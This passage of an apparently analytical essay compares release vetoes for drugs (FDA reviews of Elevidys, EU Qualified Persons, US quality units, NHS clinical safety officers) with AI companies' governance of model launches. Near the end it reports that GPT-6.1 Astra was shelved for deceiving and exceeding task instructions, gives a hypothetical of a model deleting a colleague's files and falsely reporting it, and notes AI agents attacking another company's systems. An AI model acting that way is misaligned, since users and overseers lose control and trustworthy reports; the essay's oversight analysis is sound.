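Sarepta nevertheless asked the FDA to widen the approval, noting that treated boys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster and covered ten metres 0.42 seconds faster than boys on placebo. Singer and Wang (2024), in *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*, recommended refusal. The company had not planned how to test further results if the main one failed, so the reviewers thought nobody could reliably tell these improvements from chance. They left the p-values out of their review because they considered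 them misleading.

In June 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers again. He gave Elevidys full approval for boys aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. In his second *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he called the secondary results compelling and noted that the FDA had approved other Duchenne drugs based on similar measurements.

His case for the boys who could walk was better than his critics sometimes allow. The two main timing results held up after a fairly strict correction for testing half a dozen outcomes. But two controlled trials had now missed the target Sarepta had chosen. The case was much weaker for boys who could not walk, because Sarepta had data on eight of them and no placebo group.

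In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a 16-year-old had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. In June it reported the death of a second boy who could not walk. After a third death, in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company in July to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. The FDA soon let it resume treatment of boys who could walk. In November 2025 the agency removed the approval for those who could not and added its most prominent type of warning.

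The reviewers had not predicted these deaths. They objected mainly because Sarepta had not shown the drug worked, and Marks agreed with them about the drug's safety. But if he had followed their advice, boys who could not walk would not have received Elevidys outside clinical trials. As at Davis-Besse, a refusal for lack of evidence would have given some protection against a danger that nobody fully understood.

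### What the written disagreement achieved

The reviewers' written objections did not prevent either approval. FDA staff can appeal internally, but when a senior official formally challenged the approval of an earlier Sarepta drug in 2016, the commissioner let the approval stand.

Aduhelm's critics outside the FDA could still cite the documented committee vote and statistical review when they urged insurers not to pay. The AI Now Institute, which studies the FDA as a possible model for regulating AI, describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when drug regulation is not rigorous enough.

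Marks also had to give reasons that others could check. The FDA published his first memo the day after the approval, BioPharma Dive reported. In his second memo, he gives the improvement in the speed of rising from the floor as 0.4 per second, but the range of uncertainty beside it is 0.02 to 0.07, so the correct figure is presumably 0.04. That still exceeds the 0.023 he cites as the smallest difference that matters to patients, but by much less than he suggests.

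The record shows who decided, what he knew and whom he overruled. Public Citizen, a consumer group, could quote the override from the FDA's own clinical review. Congress needed a long investigation to establish similar facts about the MAX. Written dissent is useful alongside a veto, but it is a poor substitute because a published objection does little to help a family that trusts the approval, and nobody can reverse an infusion of gene therapy.

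The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, but until recently it generally kept its refusal letters secret, which left companies free to describe a refusal as they liked. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of these letters, and it later promised to publish new ones promptly.

### Faster reviews and a lower default

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities and said it aimed to decide on those drugs in one to two months. The priorities include lower prices and manufacturing in the United States. These may be good policies, but they have nothing to do with whether a drug is safe. Newsday's opinion article *FDA turmoil* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration has tied some approvals to political considerations.

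The FDA has fewer people to do this faster work. After a mass departure of staff in 2025, it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

The FDA is also lowering the amount of evidence it usually requires. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept the arithmetic of two trials but argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work. In the earlier example, they think far more than 100 of the 1,000 drugs entering trials are good. They also expect development to become cheaper, since a single large trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, and say reviewers could examine one trial more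 carefully than two.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 already relied on one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. AJMC expects the new default to matter most for common diseases, since drugs for cancer and rare diseases often needed only one trial before. But a plausible biological explanation of how a drug works is weaker evidence than a second successful trial. Aduhelm and Elevidys both had such explanations, and their trials were disappointing.

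The FDA put the policy into draft guidance in June 2026. The draft is not binding, and it lets reviewers ask for a second trial when the first has serious limitations. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that the draft could still shift the burden onto the FDA to justify that request. A reviewer with doubts would then have to defend them to the company and perhaps to her own superiors.

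It is unclear whether the agency's scientists wanted this. According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, two agency sources said nobody had consulted scientific staff about the press release, while Makary said the staff supported the policy. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials also questioned how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

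The FDA has not always been lenient. In the same week as the announcement, it agreed to review a flu vaccine from Moderna after refusing to accept the application. One critic in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* said the one-trial policy was inconsistent with recent rejections in which the agency had demanded more evidence. An unpredictable standard may be worse than a strict one for a company planning a trial that will take years.

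The FDA's leadership has changed repeatedly. Marks left under pressure in spring 2025, after a dispute with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. over vaccines. Prasad left that July, days after the confrontation with Sarepta and amid attacks from some of the President's allies, but returned within two weeks. Makary resigned in May 2026. In November, the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him, Heidi Overton, shortly before an expected Senate committee vote (Lupkin, 2026, *White House withdraws nominee for FDA commissioner*). Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner since May, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

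His successor, Sara Brenner, is also an acting commissioner. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The President could always dismiss a commissioner, so the legal position has not changed. But an acting commissioner has not had to answer senators' questions about when she would overrule her reviewers.

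## Named individuals who release medicines and medical software

An approved drug can still leave the factory with too little active ingredient or the wrong dose on its label. European law therefore requires a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), to approve every batch, much as each new airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The role of Qualified Person (QP) dates from 1975, and its present legal basis is the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001). A company cannot get a licence to make or import medicines unless it has at least one QP at its disposal. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, explains how the QP should do the job.

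The EU has just replaced the directive. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new law enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028. According to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, the reform moves the conditions for becoming a QP into an annex but brings no "real relief".

### Who can sign

Under the 2001 directive, a QP normally needs a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical technology or biology. The course must cover 12 basic subjects, including microbiology and toxicology. The QP also needs two years' experience testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or six months with a six-year degree.

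The law is stricter about competence than about independence. Most Qualified Persons (QPs) work for the manufacturer or under contract to it, and a qualified licence holder may act as their own QP.

### What the signature covers

The QP certifies that the company made and checked a batch according to the law, good manufacturing practice and the terms of the drug's approval, which include a specification, a list of tests with a limit for each. She doesn't reconsider whether the drug is worth taking, because a medicines regulator settled that when it approved the drug. Her task is therefore closer to checking that Vogtle met its 398 criteria than to deciding whether to approve Aduhelm.

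Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that she has recorded the certification in a register. She is responsible for 21 further points but can delegate the work, such as confirming that the records are complete, that the test results meet the specification, and that the company has evaluated any change to the manufacturing process.

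The Qualified Person (QP) who certifies a medicine depends on people she may never meet. A factory in India might make the active ingredient, one in Slovenia might make the tablets, and one in Ireland might pack them. A QP at each European site can confirm that site's work if the QPs have agreed in writing who is responsible for what. For the Indian factory, the certifying QP may rely on an outside auditor's report once someone has assessed and approved the report in writing. If the finished medicine comes from outside the EU, a laboratory in a member state must analyse it again unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country.

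The certificate fits on one page. It gives the product, the batch number, the destination countries and the QP's name, signature and date. It also states that "all the manufacturing stages" fully complied with the rules, although the QP may have seen only the last one. To help address this, the annex says she should have continuing assurance that her reliance on the company's quality system is well founded.

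A batch of medicine must stay in quarantine, behind a physical barrier or a computerised lock, until the named individual responsible for its release signs. The register of certified batches must remain available to inspectors for at least five years, so they can find out who certified a batch if a defect appears later.

### A batch that got too hot

Suppose a factory makes 500,000 blood pressure tablets. The approval requires the powder to be dried at no more than 60°C. A technician reviewing the production record notices that the dryer reached 68°C for 40 minutes and reports it.

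The batch stays in quarantine while the laboratory tests it. Heat may have broken down some of the active ingredient, and the specification allows no more than 0.5 percent of the breakdown product. If the laboratory confirms a result of 0.7 percent, the QP cannot certify the batch, even though that amount would probably harm nobody and the tablets were expensive to make.

Suppose the result is 0.2 percent. The tablets pass, but the QP can't sign yet, because the company did not follow the process the regulator approved. Annex 16 lets her certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the materials and the finished product meet their registered specifications. The company must first investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its cause, in this case a faulty temperature sensor. It must also assess the risk and conclude that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

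That last condition is the difficult one. Earlier batches contained only 0.1 percent of the breakdown product, and these tablets have a shelf life of two years. Under the annex, the company should consider adding the batch to its stability programme, in which it stores samples and tests them at intervals. But those results will arrive long after patients have taken most of the tablets.

If the company once heated the same powder to 70°C for two hours and found no lasting effect, the QP has a good reason to sign. Without such evidence, nobody knows whether the effect is negligible, and she should refuse. The company would then have to produce the evidence or destroy the batch. To dry the powder at 68°C routinely, it would need the regulator's approval.

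According to the annex, departures from the approved process for biological medicines such as vaccines can have unexpected effects, so it is even harder to judge whether an effect is negligible.

### The American quality unit

American drug factories must also approve each batch, but a department holds that power rather than a named person. A federal regulation, the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, requires manufacturers to have a quality control unit that can approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Under an earlier edition in the Code of Federal Regulations, the unit's authority also covers products made under contract by other companies, and the unit must check that the factory has fully investigated any errors. A separate rule, the eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve the production records.

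An American quality unit would therefore investigate the overheated tablets in much the same way, but the rules on who holds the authority differ. US regulations require suitable education, training and experience, without prescribing a degree or creating a licensed role. If a company removes its head of quality after an argument over a batch, it has no general duty to tell the FDA. A European manufacturer must tell its regulator before a planned change of QP, and immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly.

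When a department fails, it can be hard to hold anyone in it responsible. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to felonies that included selling adulterated drugs. It agreed to pay $500 million, but prosecutors did not charge any individual.

### Liability for the boss

American law can hold individuals responsible for violations they had the power to prevent. The leading case involved John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the agency wrote to Park about them. When inspectors returned in 1972, the rodents were still there.

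*United States v. Park* (1975) records that Acme pleaded guilty but Park did not. At trial, he conceded that he was "responsible for" sanitation but said he had left it to subordinates he trusted. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250. An appeal court overturned the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three.

Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors can hold an executive criminally liable for a violation of the food and drug law by showing that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct it and that he didn't. They don't have to prove that he knew about the violation or intended it. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak, to three months each, although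 the government had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

This doctrine complements the quality unit, because a chief executive who understaffs the unit or presses it to pass a batch risks prosecution along with the people who sign. But the threat is remote, since prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly and only after a violation. Without such a rule, an executive would have a reason to avoid finding out about faults, though it may seem unfair to punish him for one he didn't know about.

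### The clinical safety officer

In England, the DCB0129 standard requires a company that makes software for the health service to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must approve the software's safety case. The officer must be a suitably experienced clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with current professional registration.

A prescribing program might, for example, display micrograms as milligrams, a thousandfold error. The company records this hazard, rates how likely and how serious it is, and explains how the software guards against it. The clinical safety officer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria the company set in its own plan. The officer is therefore in a weaker position than a QP, who can point to a limit that a regulator has approved.

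It is also less clear what her registration guarantees. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy in the field, notes that the standard does not specify whether the registration must be British. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has accepted foreign registration. Safehand doubts that someone who has never worked in the NHS, and could not practise in Britain, can properly judge a British system.

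In addition to the officer's approval, a companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or clinic to assess the risks of using the software in its own setting. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes a further approval, a Clinical Authority to Release, for suppliers that go through one of the agency's assurance schemes. The agency's safety group issues it after assessing the supplier's documents.

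The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. NHS England began a review in December 2024, partly because of the risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory but consistently found the means of enforcement insufficient, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They also identified gaps on AI and on modern software development. The software gap is a practical problem for anyone who signs off a product, because many companies now change their products in short cycles instead of delivering one finished version.

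Enforcement of the standards may become stronger. Health bodies currently have a duty to "have regard to" them, but legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from software companies. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the public consultation ends on 11 September 2026. The agency plans to publish a response explaining how it will revise the standards.

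### Whether a name helps

One named person must sign for each batch of medicine before it can go on sale. This solves a problem that committees often have, where everyone assumes that somebody else has done the check.

The QP also has a career to protect outside the company. The directive requires member states to enforce her duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend her once disciplinary proceedings begin. National law may add fines or criminal penalties. Practice differs enough between countries that an industry code, the ECA Foundation's *EQPA Code of Practice for QPs* (2024), has a separate annex on national implementation.

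But the QP still depends on her employer, as Boeing's unit members did. The directive requires the company to enable her to do her work and to report her replacement, which gives a regulator the chance to ask why she left. It does not specifically protect her from dismissal for refusing a batch. Annex 16 also does not stop a company with several QPs from taking a doubtful batch to a more accommodating one, though that QP should also take the deviation into account.

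Personal liability can also misplace blame. If an Indian supplier falsifies its records and an auditor misses it, the European QP's name is still on the certificate. Under Annex 16, the company holding the marketing approval has ultimate responsibility for the medicine, but an angry public may find it easier to blame the person who signed. A QP who fears this may reject a harmless batch, even if the medicine is scarce.

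There is little evidence on the size of these effects. There seems to be no EU-wide count of QPs whom regulators have disciplined, or of sound batches that QPs have refused to release. NHS England says that thousands of clinical safety officers have received training and that the standards have helped to identify and reduce risks, but it gives no figures for how often officers withheld approval. Comparing European and American recalls would not help much either, because the two systems also differ in their inspections and suppliers.

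A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock offers some indirect evidence from psychology. It covered experiments on how people decide when they know they must justify themselves. Accountability tended to make people think more carefully if they didn't know what their audience wanted to hear, and if the audience cared about how they reached the decision. When they knew the audience's opinion, they often drifted towards it. A QP knows her sales department wants the batch released, so it probably helps if she also has to explain her reasoning to an inspector who has no stake in the outcome.

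Even a careful and independent signer can miss a defect that her tests don't detect. In 2018, regulators learned that valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai had changed its production process in 2012, with regulators' approval, and the new process created the impurity. For years European QPs certified the tablets and American quality units passed them, because the specification set no limit for NDMA and the routine tests were not designed to find it. In 2019 European regulators introduced limits for NDMA in drugs of this type, which gave QPs a clear reason to refuse a contaminated batch.

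## Who can stop a model release inside AI companies today

No statute gives anyone at an AI company the authority that a Qualified Person has over a batch of medicine. A few people have a legal power, enforceable in court, to stop a release. More often the power rests on the company's own policy commitment, which the company can change. In some cases it rests only on practice, in that the company has held models back before and may do so again.

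### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tests its models for three abilities that could lead to such harms: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new agent as deadly as the worst known ones.

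OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what the safeguards for Critical models would be, so its framework required it to halt development of any such model until it had.

OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final decision is a judgment based on all the evidence. It sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. The FAA, by contrast, sorts aircraft failures into classes and specifies how often each class may occur.

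In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before that happened, but it had only announced a rewrite, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was therefore improvising Astra's safeguards. Whatever the quality of those safeguards, OpenAI was setting the requirements for a Critical model after it had built one.

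### From the advisory group to the chief executive

Before a release, OpenAI's staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the model has reached the High capability level, the group also gets a report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then makes the final decision.

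OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, so members can't delay a launch by not finishing their review. OpenAI must document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, so there would be an internal record if leadership overrode them.

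The advice also depends on the people who run the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In November 2026 OpenAI described a further check, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release to outsiders. OpenAI said it had held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. The review before staff use is an improvement, but it is still a company policy, and OpenAI decides what counts as passing.

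### When a rival releases first

Another clause of the framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

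The clause has some logic, because withholding dangerous help protects fewer people if anyone can already get it from another company's model. But it also makes OpenAI's criterion depend partly on its least careful competitor. The last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the rival's, though they could be only slightly stronger. The advisory group may also consider rivals' models in its ordinary assessments, for which the framework does not require a public announcement.

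An aircraft manufacturer can't ask the FAA for a weaker rule on the grounds that another company has sold an unsafe aeroplane. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because no regulator can withdraw a rival's model the way the FAA can ground an aeroplane.

### The committee that can halt a release

The strongest legal power at OpenAI comes from its October 2025 restructuring, which turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.

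The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Under it, the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out. The committee can therefore refuse a model that meets every written requirement but still looks dangerous, which addresses one weakness that the Boeing 737 MAX exposed.

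The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a separate contract. OpenAI has not published the wording. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders therefore don't know which decisions the right covers, or whether it is a true power of approval or only a veto.

Other terms protect the committee's authority. The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing it. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. That duty applies to directors, but an executive makes the first decision on a release.

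The directors may also find it hard to set profits aside. For most of the year after the restructuring, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the other committee members were overseeing a company they helped to run. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two directors, including Kolter, did not serve on both boards.

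The second appears to be the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

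When the deal was announced, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role." There is some evidence that it has been active. It has made two formal requests for delay, and Kolter testified that it had also often asked for more data before its final review, which delayed models too, and that nobody had objected. But the public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have their own staff to help question the company's evidence.

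### When a company's promise becomes enforceable

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets the state penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety plan. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it.

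OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this law and for European rules. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels and to document why it considers the risk acceptable, but here too the company itself judges what is acceptable.

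The plan, which the state can enforce, omits some of the older framework's commitments. One of these is to halt development at Critical, the commitment that would do the most to stop a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain reads the omissions as a sign that OpenAI is less committed to those commitments. A more charitable explanation is that lawyers put as little as possible into a document that can lead to fines.

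California can also use older laws. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked another company's systems. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes.

### Anthropic's policy and its trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. From 2023, the policy committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, with some room to loosen the rules if a less careful developer went ahead. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Time magazine, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it led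 the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports that explain why it has decided to proceed, instead of committing to a fixed rule for stopping. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that these reports cover both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's model adds to that from existing models. The company can therefore report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead. This is more candid than a promise it might not keep, but a model can't fail this kind of report the way an aircraft or a batch of tablets can fail a safety check.

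A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company gave the job to Jared Kaplan in 2024. Under the 2025 version of the policy, staff could anonymously report possible violations to the officer, and Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided together whether a model had adequate safeguards. Kaplan therefore had more authority than OpenAI's advisory group, but he was also a senior executive with a founder's stake in the company.

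Anthropic's main legal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they control the other three seats. The trust's four directors could outvote those three, and a board majority can normally replace a chief executive.

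The trustees' power over directors would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch, because they would have to learn of the danger and then persuade or replace their directors before the board could overrule management. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who discussed the company's share prospectus with Stokel-Walker, had not seen any explicit requirement in it to leave release decisions to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees.

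The scaling policy partly fills this gap. According to GovAI, if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and the trust must approve it. The trustees then nearly have a veto over the model. But this approval right comes from the policy, which is much easier to change than the trust's power over directors.

Anthropic has recently been stricter than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is voluntary, and the same executives can end it.

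### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the trust or the foundation's committee. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its release rules are company policy. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind checks whether models have reached "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. When a model reaches a level that involves misuse, staff prepare a safety case, and general release has to wait until a corporate governance body formally approves the case as adequate. The framework names several internal councils that may review the company's response to a dangerous capability, but it does not make them independent of management or specify what happens if a senior executive disagrees.

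Outsiders have also had trouble checking Google's practice. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later.

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, had a weaker arrangement with a more exact criterion. Its August 2025 risk framework set two scores for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The framework assigned staff to manage particular risks, but it gave no independent reviewer the power to refuse a release.

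An engineer at xAI could therefore have pointed to a failed test more easily than one at OpenAI or Anthropic. But a numerical threshold makes refusal easier to defend only when the model misses it, and this one was so easy to meet that a model could have lied in 49 of 100 such tests and still passed.

The table compares the four companies on the six questions. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI describe the 2025 frameworks.

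| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Chief executive or delegate; a foundation committee can halt release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy); board and trust in some cases | Internal governance bodies | Management |
| Where does the power come from? | Company policy; for the committee, a state agreement and a contract | Company policy; for the trust, its right to appoint directors | Company policy | Company policy |
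| What is the criterion? | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | A reasoned case in a risk report | An adequate safety case | Two test scores |
| Who produces the evidence? | Staff, with some outside testing | Staff, with some outside review | Staff, with outside experts as needed | Mainly staff |
| How can someone override it? | The chief executive can reject advice; the committee can stop him | The trust can change the board's majority | No stated procedure | No stated procedure |
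| What happens after release? | Reviews if safeguards seem to fail | Further risk reports | Updates to the safety case | Possible shutdown in an emergency |

### The case for leaving the decision with executives

Executives can see the unreleased model, the test results and the plans for its use, while an outside director sees a summary. If someone discovers that a model is helping people break into hospitals, a chief executive can order staff to withdraw it the same day, even on a Sunday. If one person makes the decision, it is also clear who is responsible.

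The need for speed is a good reason to let a chief executive withdraw a model, but a much weaker reason to let them release one, since a launch can usually wait a week. The staff who ran the tests may also know more about the model than the chief executive does. At Boeing, the executives who approved the stronger version of the MCAS flight-control software did not know some of the most important facts about it.

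Accountability depends on whether anyone can discipline the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about AI safety, so the episode isn't an example of a failed safety veto. It does show that a board's legal power over the chief executive may not be enough when employees and investors oppose its decision.

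The main objection to leaving the decision with executives is that they have much to gain from a launch. Their companies need revenue to pay for computing power, and their own wealth and reputations depend on staying ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that commercial competition can lower standards but argues that it can also raise them. When new recruits have chosen Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to let rival companies know, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

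Recruits can reward a company for practices they can see, such as publishing risk reports or letting in outside assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026. They are less likely to hear about an unreleased model that an executive should have stopped but didn't. Amodei's essay also asks for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, rather than relying on good example alone.

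## AI launches that were stopped, restricted or allowed to proceed

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in safety tests. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, despite giving it the highest risk rating for cyberattacks under its own policy. The two decisions dealt with different dangers, though they look inconsistent.

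### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had called off the launch. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones, and it was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task. Ray adds that it did so without checking back for further instructions.

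Exceeding instructions and deceiving users are more dangerous together. Suppose a user asks a model to free up space on an office server. A model that exceeds its instructions might delete a colleague's files, and a deceptive one might then report that it had removed only duplicates. The user would normally rely on that report to learn what had been deleted. The danger also grows with the model's independence. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the main improvement expected from GPT-6.1 Astra was in handling tasks without human help.

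Jain announced the decision, but Sam Altman, his delegate or the foundation's safety committee could have made it. It also isn't clear whether anyone senior wanted to go ahead. The cancellation therefore doesn't show whether a safety reviewer at OpenAI could stop a launch that Altman wanted.

OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model. Jackson reports that the company will use this model for future versions of GPT-6 while it works on the failings.

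### Why GPT-6 Astra went ahead

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

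A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While exploiting them, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. In a separate expert-led assessment, it found a way to run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

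On 1 September the company rated Astra Critical. It had published the threshold beforehand, tested the model against it and reported an unwelcome result, much as a good approval system should require. But the rating only required stronger safeguards, and the company judged that those it had added were enough.

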